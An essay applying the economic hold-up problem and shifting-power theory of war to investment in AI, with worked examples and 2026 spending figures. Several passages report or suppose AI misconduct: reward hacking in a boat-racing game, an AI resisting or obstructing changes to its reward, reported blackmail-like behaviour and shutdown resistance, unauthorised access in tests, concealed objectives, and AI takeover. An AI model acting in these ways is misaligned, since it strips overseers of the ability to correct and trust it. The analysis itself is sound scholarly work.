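# The Hold-Up Problem and the Creators of AI

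## How the hold-up problem works

In the economics of contracts, the hold-up problem arises when one party pays for something useful mainly to one partner before the two have agreed on a binding price. Once the money is spent, the partner can demand better terms, because the investor has nowhere else to take what it bought. An investor who foresees this may decide not to invest, and then both sides miss a gain they could have shared. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to explain why some firms buy their suppliers instead of just buying from them, and later applied it to fields as different as wage bargaining and international trade. Humanity is now spending heavily on AI systems that may one day be powerful enough to set their own terms. Whether that spending is open to hold-up depends on whether it meets the conditions the economic argument requires.

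### A supplier and a buyer

A supplier has one unit of a component that is worth 10 to one buyer. The supplier can spend 8 to adapt it to the buyer's machinery, which would raise its value to the buyer to 22. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else, adapted or not. The investment is worth making because it adds 12 of value at a cost of 8, so the pair would have 14 to share (22 − 8) instead of 10, a net gain of 4.

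Now suppose the two have signed no contract. The supplier first decides whether to adapt the unit, and the buyer then names a price, which the supplier can accept or reject. Economists solve a game like this from the last move to the first.

At the last move, the supplier holds a unit that nobody else wants, so it accepts any price above zero. One move earlier, the buyer knows this and offers next to nothing, whether the unit is worth 10 or 22. The supplier can follow the same reasoning at the first move. It would lose 8 by adapting the unit and roughly break even by leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone. The buyer gets an unadapted unit almost free, and the gain of 4 from adapting it is lost.

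The buyer loses by this too. If the buyer could make a binding promise to pay 9 for an adapted unit, both would sign, because the supplier would come out 1 ahead and the buyer would have 13 instead of 10. But after the supplier has spent the 8, a buyer who cares only about money does better by breaking the promise. The supplier knows this, so the promise is worthless without something to enforce it.

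The 8 does not affect the final price because it is a *sunk cost*, money that the supplier cannot recover whatever happens next. The supplier could truthfully complain to the buyer about having spent it, but the complaint would not change either side's alternatives.

### The underinvestment rule

A buyer who can dictate the price is the extreme case. In a survey of the theory, *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, Schmitz (2001) compares it with two others. If the seller has all the bargaining power, she makes the final offer, charges the buyer the full value of the good and collects the whole return on her investment, so she invests the right amount. If each side has an even chance of making the final offer, each can expect half of whatever there is to share, so the seller again invests too little.

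Under an even split, the supplier does better by not adapting. If it adapts, it receives half of 22 and is left with 11 − 8 = 3. If it doesn't, it receives half of 10, which is 5. The supplier's 11 more than covers the cost of 8, but investing is worthwhile only if the investor's share of the added value exceeds the cost, and half of the added 12 is only 6.

In general, if an investment costs C and adds V to the value of the deal, the two parties together gain whenever V is greater than C. An investor who will receive a share s of the added value invests only if s × V is at least C. In the example, s must be at least two thirds. With an even split, the investor turns down every project that returns less than double its cost, including many that would have made both sides better off.

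Most investments can vary in size, and the same reasoning applies to how much to invest. Let v(I) be the value created by investing an amount I, and let v'(I) be the value added by the last unit of money, which falls as I rises. The two parties together want to maximise v(I) − I, so they would invest until the last unit spent adds exactly one unit of value, where v'(I) = 1. The investor, who receives a share s of the value, wants to maximise s·v(I) − I and so stops where s·v'(I) = 1. With a half share, the investor stops when one more unit of money would still create two units of value.

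An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Let an investment of I add 8√I to the value of the deal.

| Investor's share of added value | Amount invested | Value added | Investor's net gain | Partner's gain | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| three quarters | 9 | 24 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| half | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| a quarter | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

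Halving the investor's share cuts the investment to a quarter. The partner's column rises and then falls because, beyond the halfway point, a partner with more bargaining power loses more from reduced investment than it gains from a larger share.

The share s stands for bargaining power, which is the weakest part of the theory. Schmitz points out that economists have no accepted way to predict which bargaining game two parties will play. The direction of the effect is clear for any share below one, but its size depends on the value the modeller assumes for s.

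The rule also has exceptions. Schmitz (2012), in *The Hold-Up Problem, Innovations, and Limited Liability*, first derives it for an inventor doing research for one customer, who stops where the marginal cost of research equals his bargaining power times the marginal gain. Schmitz then assumes that the inventor has no money, and that turning the discovery into a product takes further effort from him, which the customer cannot observe. The customer cannot fine him for failing, so it has to promise a reward for success that more than covers the effort. Better discoveries take more effort to develop, so they bring larger rewards. In Schmitz's numerical example, a high-quality discovery raises the two parties' joint payoff by 3 compared with a low-quality one, but raises the payoff of an inventor with no bargaining power by about 4.1, so he invests too much. An investor with little bargaining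 power can therefore keep part of the return if his partner still needs work from him that it cannot observe.

Underinvestment also depends on when the parties can invest. The standard model allows one round of investment followed by one round of bargaining. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that they need not underinvest if both are patient enough. The supplier in the example cannot keep investing once bargaining begins.

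### What leaves an investment exposed

The buyer in the example has power over the seller only because no other customer would pay 22 for the adapted unit. An investment is *relationship-specific* to the degree that it is worth more with one particular partner than with anyone else. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to show how to measure this.

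The owner of the press has installed it for a publisher, B, who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and buying and installing it works out to another $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even at the agreed price. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher, C, would pay up to $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

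An asset's *quasi-rent* is the difference between what it earns with its present partner and what it would earn in its next best use. If the alternative is moving the press, the quasi-rent is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. B can capture only $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day of this, because the owner would switch to C if B offered less than $3,500. Without C, B could capture the full $3,000 by pushing the price down to about $2,500, below which the owner would do better to move the press. These calculations leave out the $4,000 a day for buying and installing the press because that cost is sunk, and the owner will keep the press running even without recovering it.

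This power comes from the expense of moving the press once it is installed, which ties the owner to B. It differs from ordinary monopoly power because B can have it even if B is one of many publishers and many firms competed to install the press.

The seller can also hold up the buyer. A daily newspaper cannot wait a week for another printer, so the owner of its press can demand more than $5,500 by threatening to withdraw the press, or by claiming sudden breakdowns and high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues note that the threat can work even where it is illegal, because a short stoppage does damage long before a court rules. They add that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who plan months ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not. Magazines fall in between and tend to rely on long contracts with outside printers. This pattern fits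 the theory, but Klein and colleagues present such cases as suggestive and call for more systematic testing.

*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009), the Nobel lecture of the economist Oliver Williamson, extends the examples beyond machines to sites, brand names, supplier capacity dedicated to one customer, and people's skills. Some of this specificity develops without anyone planning it, as when two firms learn each other's ways by working together. Firms can also avoid specificity by choosing a more general-purpose product that performs somewhat worse. This is a less visible form of underinvestment, because the supplier still builds a product, but one that suits the buyer less well.

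Specificity would do little harm if the supplier and the buyer could sign an enforceable contract fixing the price of an adapted unit at, say, 15. One obstacle is that a judge may have no way to tell whether the supplier has adapted the unit properly, even though both parties usually can. Economists call such an investment observable but *unverifiable*. Schmitz explains in a survey that if a court could verify the seller's effort, the parties could write it into the contract. If a court could verify only the seller's cost and the good's value to the buyer, the contract could order trade whenever it is worthwhile and award the whole surplus to the seller, who would compensate the buyer with a lump sum at the start. Most of the literature therefore studies the case in which both parties know everything relevant and the court can verify none of it. In a later paper, Che and Sákovics name unverifiable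 investment and relationship-specific investment as the two conditions that make hold-up particularly hard to overcome.

The other obstacle is limited foresight. An *incomplete contract* does not cover every situation that matters, and Williamson held that every complex contract is incomplete, because the people who write it cannot think of everything. Most gaps are harmless. In the handbook chapter *Transaction Cost Economics*, Tadelis and Williamson (2012) argue that the danger comes from large, unplanned disturbances, which raise the stakes enough for one side to abandon the spirit of the deal and insist on its literal terms. They add that courts cannot fill the gap quickly or knowledgeably enough to help.

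Klein and colleagues used General Motors and Fisher Body as an example of hold-up. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year agreement with Fisher for closed metal car bodies, which required specialised stamping machines. To protect Fisher's investment, General Motors promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. Because that promise would have let Fisher overcharge, the contract also set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, capped it by comparison with the prices Fisher charged other customers and those other makers charged, and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed cars then soared. Fisher's output per unit of capital rose, General Motors came to think the price formula far too generous, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it completed a merger with Fisher.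 Ronald Coase, the economist whose 1937 article on the nature of the firm had started this line of research, later sharply disputed that account of events. The story still illustrates the mechanism, since each clause that protected one company exposed the other to new demands, and the 1919 contract made no provision for the market of 1924.

Schmitz found no clear definition of an incomplete contract in the literature. Theorists often compare a few simple contracts and show that each leads to underinvestment, but a contract they didn't consider might have solved the problem. Some contracts, such as option contracts, restore the right level of investment in certain settings.

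### From appropriable rents to a formal model

Klein and colleagues took the phrase "hold up" from Victor Goldberg, who had used it in 1976 to explain some government regulation as protection for people who depend on a single provider. Their own term was "the appropriation of quasi-rents", and Klein (1988) treated the two terms as synonyms in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*. The economists Watson and Wignall credit both Klein and colleagues' 1978 paper and Williamson's work of the mid-1970s with first describing the problem.

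Williamson described how the problem develops over time. Before a contract is signed, a buyer may have many qualified bidders, and competition among them keeps the terms fair. The winner then invests in equipment or know-how specific to that buyer, and from then on the losing bidders are no longer real alternatives. Williamson called this change from many bidders to two parties who depend on each other the *fundamental transformation*. Because of it, competition at the start doesn't guarantee competition later, when the contract needs adjusting or comes up for renewal.

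Neither account contained a formal proof that investment falls. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) supplied one for a firm that buys capital and then bargains with a union over wages. Mark Roberts, an economist at Nottingham, explains the result intuitively. The firm has already paid for its machines by the time the wage talks begin, so the workers need not accept lower wages to help cover the cost. Bargaining over wages when the firm invests does not solve the problem if the workers can reopen the deal afterwards.

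Grout proved that if the union has any power at all, investment is lower than it would be under binding contracts. The firm behaves as though capital were more expensive than it is, at an imaginary price that combines the purchase price with the resale value. If p is the purchase price, r the resale value and s the firm's share of what the two sides bargain over, the imaginary price works out as

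p + ((1 − s)/s) × (p − r).

Only the part of an investment that a firm cannot recover distorts its decision. For example, if a machine costs 100 and can be resold for 40, a firm that expects half of the surplus treats the machine as if it cost 160. If the machine had no resale value, the figure would be 200, which is the rule s·v'(I) = 1 in another form. If the firm could resell the machine for the full 100, it would treat the cost as 100 and would not underinvest.

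Grout also proved that when a union's power is above a critical level, more power leaves it worse off, because the firm has bought so little capital that there is little to share. That critical level depends on how profits respond to investment. Shareholders lose at every level of union power. Starting two years later, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and then Hart and John Moore, built on this kind of model to develop a theory of who should own the assets when no contract can settle everything.

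### Foresight and property rights in the standard model

In the formal models, unlike the story of the printing press, everyone foresees the hold-up. The supplier in the example never spends the 8, so the buyer never makes the insulting offer, and an onlooker would see only a plain unit sold at a low price. The harm is that the supplier never adapts the unit. Klein and colleagues reached the same conclusion about contracts. If the parties foresee that one of them will renege, they either include a payment large enough to make honesty worthwhile or do no business. They wrote that "neither party would invest" in the specialised dies that stamp out body parts for one model of car under separate ownership. People may also spend money to protect themselves, by keeping larger stocks or paying for standby facilities they would not otherwise want.

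Investors lose a sunk investment only when they fail to foresee the hold-up. Klein and colleagues allowed for this by letting the two sides estimate the gains from cheating differently. A press owner who underestimates how much the publisher could gain by cheating will ask for too little protection, and will then suffer the kind of loss that the word "hold-up" suggests. The models assume a level of foresight, but how much real people and firms have is an empirical question.

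The models also assume that courts protect whatever the investor owns, even though they may be unable to enforce a promise about an investment they cannot verify. The buyer can offer the supplier a very low price but cannot take the unit without the supplier's agreement. In Schmitz's survey, trade after the investment is voluntary, and if bargaining fails the outcome is "no trade", with each side keeping what it has. This limits the investor's losses. If someone else would pay 5 for the adapted unit, the supplier can refuse anything less than 5, and the press owner can reclaim the press and earn $1,000 a day with it elsewhere. Williamson made the related point that even when firms settle nearly all their contract disputes privately, the possibility of going to court as a last resort limits what each can threaten.

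Without that floor, the partner could take the whole asset, including the part that would have kept its value elsewhere, without paying anything. Klein and colleagues touched on such a case in a footnote about private investment in politically unstable countries. There, the government that may turn on the investor also defines and enforces the property rights the investor relies on.

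## Whether building AI fits the model

The hold-up argument requires an investor to have spent money on something worth much more with one partner than with any other, and to be unable to recover that money. Their contract must leave the partner room to demand more. The argument also assumes that the investor can lose only what it put in. Spending on AI meets some of these conditions. For others, the answer depends on whether the partner is one AI model or AI systems in general.

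### How much of the money is sunk

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the year, largely on AI data centres. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

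Some companies that train the leading models rent most of their computing power, or "compute". The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus for a share offering in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models.

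The research money is sunk, because nobody can get back the compute that an experiment has used. Data centre owners, however, can rent their capacity to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX now rents out part of the capacity it built to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. In Grout's formula, only the gap between purchase price and resale value distorts an investor's decision, and that gap is small while other AI companies are short of chips. But a high resale value protects an owner only against trouble with one model or one customer. If AI systems in general held out for better terms, the chips would lose most of their buyers at once.

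Long-term commitments fall in between. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and leases on chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion. It owes much of this no matter how little its customers use, so it has in effect sunk that money before paying it, except for whatever it could recover by subletting.

### Whether the spending is tied to one AI

If a developer's newest model began to withhold its best work, the developer could return to an earlier model, train a new one or train this one further. The quasi-rent at stake would be how much more the newest model earns than the best of these substitutes would, and today that difference is modest.

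One reason is that little of a developer's research spending goes into any particular model. Epoch AI found that final training runs, the runs that produce released models, use a small fraction of research compute. The estimate for the Chinese developer MiniMax is about 12 per cent, excluding its Hailuo models. If Anthropic's share were similar, about $1.2 billion of its $9.7 billion would be tied to specific models, and the rest would have bought methods and experience that carry over to the next model. Customers also have substitutes. Since January 2026, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

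Substitutes protect a developer only while it can switch to them. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that it could lose visibility into its own operations as a result. This growing reliance resembles Williamson's fundamental transformation, in which a buyer with many bidders comes to depend on the one it chose. The dependence could go further than in Williamson's cases, because a replacement model built with the incumbent's help might share the incumbent's aims and so not be an independent bidder.

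In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider the extreme case of "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They think one such system may come to dominate the others, and they treat an AI takeover as irreversible because AI's capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. After a takeover, data centres and power stations would earn their owners only what the AI allowed, however many other uses they had. The investment would become highly specific because the AI controlled the assets, whereas the printing press was tied to its publisher by the expense of moving it.

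### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A developer cannot sign a contract with an AI it has yet to build, but it must specify what the AI should do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this specification to a contract. Their main example is the *reward function*, which assigns each action in each situation a score that a learning system tries to maximise. A complete contract would likewise fix a human employee's reward for every action in every circumstance.

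Designers fall short of this for many of the same reasons lawyers do. They cannot think of every circumstance, and working out more of them takes time and money. They also have goals they do not know how to express to a learning algorithm, much as the parties to a contract may know facts they cannot prove in court. Sometimes designers leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system scored highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race.

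Gaps in a reward function can do more damage than gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and does not mention the vase in her path. She walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she would be legally liable, her employer would object and she would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing comparable to fill the gap, so it knocks the vase over.

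They also find a risk of hold-up in this setting. If designers discover that the original reward was wrong, they will want to change it, but an AI still pursuing that reward would count the change as a loss. In an ordinary contract, the party that wants a change has to pay the other to accept it, and the old contract is the starting point for bargaining. Designers might similarly have to "buy out" a powerful AI, which would then have a reason to make the change difficult, for instance by withholding information they need.

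In 2018 this was speculation about systems that might never exist. Anthropic's prospectus makes parts of it less speculative. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company said AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set. These incidents bear on whether an AI could resist its developer, as it would need to do to hold out for better terms, though none of them involved bargaining over the return on an investment.

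The specification of an AI is therefore at least as incomplete as the contracts in the hold-up literature. In one respect it is worse, because a supplier facing hold-up at least knows that the buyer wants a low price, while a developer may be no more able than a court to tell what its AI's objectives are. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well their aims match its own.

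### A partner that does not yet exist

The buyer in the supplier's example exists from the start and could discuss terms before the supplier spends anything, but a new AI does not exist while its developer is paying to create it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people do not think of designers and machines as bargaining over the reward function. They describe the relationship as cooperative at first because the designer sets the goal. Conflict becomes possible once training has begun and the AI's goal differs from what people want. Growiec and Prettner add that conflict does not require consciousness or hostility, only that the AI and humans have competing uses for something such as energy or computing power.

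This condition fails, but hold-up can still occur. The reasoning runs backwards from the last move and requires only a party that can refuse to cooperate at that point, whether or not that party was present when the investor spent the money.

The AI does not yet exist when the developer invests in it, which rules out any remedy that needs its consent in advance, such as Schmitz's contract with a lump sum paid at the start. The developer can discuss terms with existing models while investing in their successors, but those models' answers would not bind the successors.

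On the other hand, a developer can shape what its partner wants, which a supplier cannot do with a buyer. If the supplier could train the buyer to prefer paying 15 for the adapted unit, it could invest without a contract. AI researchers call the task of making an AI's goals fit what people want the *alignment problem*. Developers have no hold-up to fear to the extent that they solve this problem, but if they choose the AI's preferences badly, they may not find out until after they have invested.

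### A loss larger than the investment

Suppose the supplier who spent 8 on adapting a component also owns a workshop worth 100. In the hold-up game, the supplier can lose the 8 but keeps the workshop. Suppose instead that the adapted component also lets the buyer seize the workshop. The supplier could then lose 108, and neighbours who never dealt with the buyer could lose their workshops too. Hold-up theory accounts for the loss of the 8 spent on the component, but not for the loss of the workshops.

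A powerful AI that did not respect property would be in the position of this second buyer. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that has no concern for human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. The AI steals the zinc if it would lose nothing by stealing it. Its decision does not depend on whether the zinc's owner helped pay for the AI.

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Such a loss is unrelated to the $9.7 billion the company spent on research computing in half a year, and it could fall on people who spent nothing.

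The analogy is weakest in its assumption that property is protected. The hold-up model can describe an AI that bargains hard within a working legal system, but not one that can ignore that system.

### Who the investor is

In the supplier example, the same firm decides to make the investment, pays for it and bears the loss. In AI, different people fill these roles. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how widely the roles can be divided even within one company.

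After the offering, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, also through shares without economic rights. Another class of shares, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, has full economic rights but no vote. So Anthropic's backers can decline to provide more money, but most of them have little say in what Anthropic builds with the money it has.

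| Group | What it pays | What it decides | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' founders and managers | Their work, and mostly other people's money | What to build and how fast | Their own stakes, plus everything that other people could lose |
| Shareholders, lenders and cloud companies | Most of the money | Whether to provide more | Their money, plus everything that other people could lose |
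| States | Public funds | What the law allows | Tax revenue, military advantage and, at worst, the power to govern |
| People whose writing trained the models | Work they did earlier, usually for other reasons | Very little | Some future income, plus everything that other people could lose |
| Humanity at large | Little directly | Very little | Possibly everything |

The hold-up model fits shareholders and developers best, since they put in money for a return that a powerful AI might later refuse them. It fits writers poorly, because an author who published a novel in 1990 was not investing in an AI system and could not have written less for fear of hold-up decades later. Authors who are deciding what to write now might write less if they expect AI to capture the value of their work. Earlier authors may have a good moral claim to a share of the returns, but they would have to base it on something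 other than underinvestment.

States can be investors too. Thompson notes that the governments of the United States and China are putting billions into advanced AI. Unlike shareholders, they can forbid a project within their borders, but this gives them no control over projects elsewhere.

Humanity as a whole has made no investment decision. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, but this duty gives them no vote. Anyone who speaks of "humanity's investment" is adding up the spending of people who chose to build AI and attributing their choice to everyone. Whether people who would have built AI on any terms can still claim a return from it is a separate question about policies of honouring bargains.

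### Why the spending is so heavy

The model predicts that investors who expect hold-up will invest too little. But capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

High spending does not by itself refute the underinvestment rule, because the rule compares actual investment with the amount that would be best for both parties, and nobody knows that amount for AI. Developers might spend even more if they were certain of keeping the return. A better test would be whether developers cut back when they come to expect more powerful AI. So far they appear to do the reverse. Growiec and Prettner observe that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance that AI causes human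 extinction at about 10–25 per cent while continuing to develop it at full speed.

Growiec and Prettner's own model suggests that the best amount of spending on AI may be lower than what companies now spend. In the model, a benevolent planner weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. If the planner cannot reduce the risk to zero, it would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. That result can be reversed if well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, because the gains can then outweigh even extinction. Whether or not well-being has such a limit, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that the serious underinvestment is in safety research. Hold-up would be an odd explanation for a shortage of safety research alone, since it should discourage spending on AI as a whole.

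Developers may be investing heavily because they expect to be paid before any AI could hold them up. If customers had paid the supplier 9 before the buyer named its price, the supplier would have recovered its 8 whatever the buyer did next. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 exceeded the $12.1 billion it spent on computing for customers and research combined. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Developers also have reason to earn back the cost of each model quickly, because their lead over downloadable models is short. This explanation is the best documented and accounts well for past spending. It accounts less well for commitments of up to $750 billion, which Anthropic has to meet out of future revenue while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

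A developer may also go ahead because other people would bear most of a disaster. Let C be the cost of building an AI, R the developer's revenue, V the value to everyone, q the probability of catastrophe and L the total loss if it happens. If the developer bears only a fraction b of that loss, it builds when

R − C > q × b × L,

whereas building is worthwhile for everyone together only when

V − C > q × L.

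With invented figures of C = 10, R = 20, V = 50, q = 10 per cent, L = 1,000 and b = 1 per cent, the developer expects a profit of 10 and a loss of 1, so it builds. Everyone together expects a gain of 40 and a loss of 100, and would prefer that the developer not build. The result is too much investment, whereas hold-up produces too little. Anthropic's warning about insurance suggests that b is small in practice, because neither the company nor its insurers could compensate the victims of the worst outcomes.

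Rivalry strengthens this effect. If a competitor will build an equally dangerous system anyway, and the developer's own project would not add to the danger, the developer faces the same expected loss whether or not it builds, so the loss does not affect its decision. In the example, even a developer that bore the whole loss (b = 100 per cent) would expect to lose 100 either way and would still gain 10 by building. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research, and that any slowdown must cover the whole industry. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to say that it cannot slow down alone. But Growiec and Prettner describe the same pressure on firms in general, which hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so would otherwise undercut them.

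Finally, some investors may not believe in the danger. Growiec and Prettner cite expert estimates of the probability of extinction that range from zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky). Anthropic's prospectus contains about 94 pages of warnings, but companies routinely list every risk they can think of, so buying the shares after reading it is weak evidence that someone accepts the warnings. Disbelief probably explains some of the investment, but it cannot explain why executives who put the risk at 10 per cent or more continue. Rivalry and the spreading of losses must be their main reasons.

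### The problem of shifting power

Political scientists have studied a related problem that can arise without any prior investment. War harms both sides, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why they may fail to agree even if neither is mistaken about the other's strength or aims.

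Suppose one state is growing stronger relative to another. The rising state would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest, and the weakening state would gladly accept. But once the rising state is strong, it will do better by demanding more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The weakening state can foresee this, so it may attack while its chances are still good, even if it does not expect the other to attack later. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

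Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. Two sides share a continuing flow of benefits. Either can start a war, which permanently destroys a fraction d of the flow and gives the rest to the winner. The rising side would win now with probability p, and later with probability p + Δ. If the declining side fights now, it can expect a share of (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, it must later give the rising side as much as that side could win by fighting, and it keeps 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). When both sides care enough about the future, the declining side does better by fighting now if

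Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the benefits and that the rising side has a 10 per cent chance of winning now. The declining side can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting. If the rising side's chance will grow to 30 per cent, the declining side can get 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 by waiting, so it keeps the peace. If the chance will grow to 60 per cent, waiting leaves it with only 0.52, so it fights. With these numbers, the declining side fights if the rising side's chance will grow by more than 25 percentage points.

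If people are the declining side and AI is the rising one, this calculation doesn't depend on what people spent to create the AI. If a hobbyist could build a superintelligent system for $1,000, at most $1,000 would be at risk under hold-up theory, but on Powell's account people could lose most of what they have through the shift in power.

The speed of the change also matters. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's about states that bargain over territory, where each piece of land makes its owner stronger. War requires a sudden jump in power. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the declining side keeps conceding, because at each step it would do no better by fighting. Handing work and decisions over to AI one task at a time could follow the same course, with people gradually losing control and never reaching a point at which resisting would leave them better off.

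The same difficulty arises inside countries. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in 2003 why politics has no equivalent of the Coase theorem, under which people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. He answered that those who hold political power cannot commit to using it in a particular way, because nobody outside can enforce the promise. Powell finds that his condition also explains the coups and costly transitions to democracy in models that Acemoglu built with the political scientist James Robinson.

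The two diagnoses lead to different expectations:

| | Hold-up | Shifting power |
|---|---|---|
| What exposes people | Money they have already spent on AI | Losing the ability to resist AI |
| Who is exposed | Those who paid | Everyone |
| What people do if they foresee it | Spend less on AI | Refuse to build it, restrict it or attack it early |
| What makes it worse | More unrecoverable spending and a smaller share of the return | A larger and faster jump in AI's power |
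| What would help | A more secure share of the return | A slower shift, or limits that the stronger side cannot undo |

Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength, because doing so can avoid an attack. An AI that wanted people's cooperation might accept limits for the same reason, provided people could verify them.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the shifting-power account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the fighting. The objection also applies to refusing to build a powerful AI system, because another company or country can build it instead. A refusal prevents the shift in power only if it covers everyone and lasts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk that one would attack another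 that was close to building superintelligence.

Heavy spending on AI does not rule out either diagnosis, even though people who foresaw either problem should be holding back. Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker, and humanity is not one. Powell points out that factions within a country can bring about a war that the country would have avoided if it had acted as a unit. Developers who profit early, bear little of the potential loss and fear their rivals can bring about a shift in power that people as a whole would have refused.

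If AI becomes strong enough to disregard the law, shifting power describes humanity's position better than hold-up does. Hold-up still reasonably describes a narrower case, in which courts protect property and a developer depends on a capable model it cannot cheaply replace.

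## Ownership and integration as protection for the investor

Owning the right assets may leave a supplier better off if bargaining breaks down, even when it cannot get a binding promise about price. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explain how. Economists call this explanation the property rights theory of the firm.

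### Who decides where the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart define ownership using the example of a publisher that hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. New information then makes a second printing profitable, but the contract does not mention one. A contract can give the publisher *specific rights* over the press, such as its use for one print run. Whoever owns the press holds the *residual control rights*, which cover everything the contract leaves open, and so decides whether the second printing goes ahead.

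Both sides gain from a second printing, so they will agree to it whoever owns the press, but ownership affects the price. A printer who owns the press can refuse to run it until the publisher pays enough. If the publisher owns the press, it can hire someone else to run it, so the printer can charge only for his labour.

This later difference in price changes how much each side invests at the start. An owner would do better than a non-owner if talks failed, so it also gets better terms when they succeed. It therefore keeps more of what its investment adds and has more reason to invest. In Grossman and Hart's model, all the waste occurs when the parties invest, because they always agree on the best use of the assets once they know what it is.

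Klein, Williamson and others had explained why dealing with a separate firm can be costly, but not why a supplier who sells his company and stays on to manage it should become any less self-interested. Their accounts also left open what limits the size of firms. If merging always reduced haggling, a buyer could take over its supplier, leave everything as it was, and step in only where that made the pair better off. Every merger would then be an improvement, and firms would grow without limit.

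Grossman and Hart answer that the new owner cannot commit to such restraint, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance. Suppose a power station beside a coal mine has a boiler that turns out to run badly on high-ash coal. If the station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig cleaner coal from another part of the mine. If the mine owns the station, it can order changes to the boiler. Either owner can push the cost of the problem onto the other business, and the manager of that business, expecting this, invests less in it.

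### The supplier's return on adapting

In the running example, the supplier can spend 8 to adapt a component, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. With equal bargaining power, the supplier receives half of the added 12, or 6. This is less than the 8 it would spend, so it does not adapt the component. Suppose finishing the component requires a particular machine. If the buyer owns the machine and the two fail to agree, the supplier cannot finish the component and sell it to someone else, so adapting it still brings the supplier only 6.

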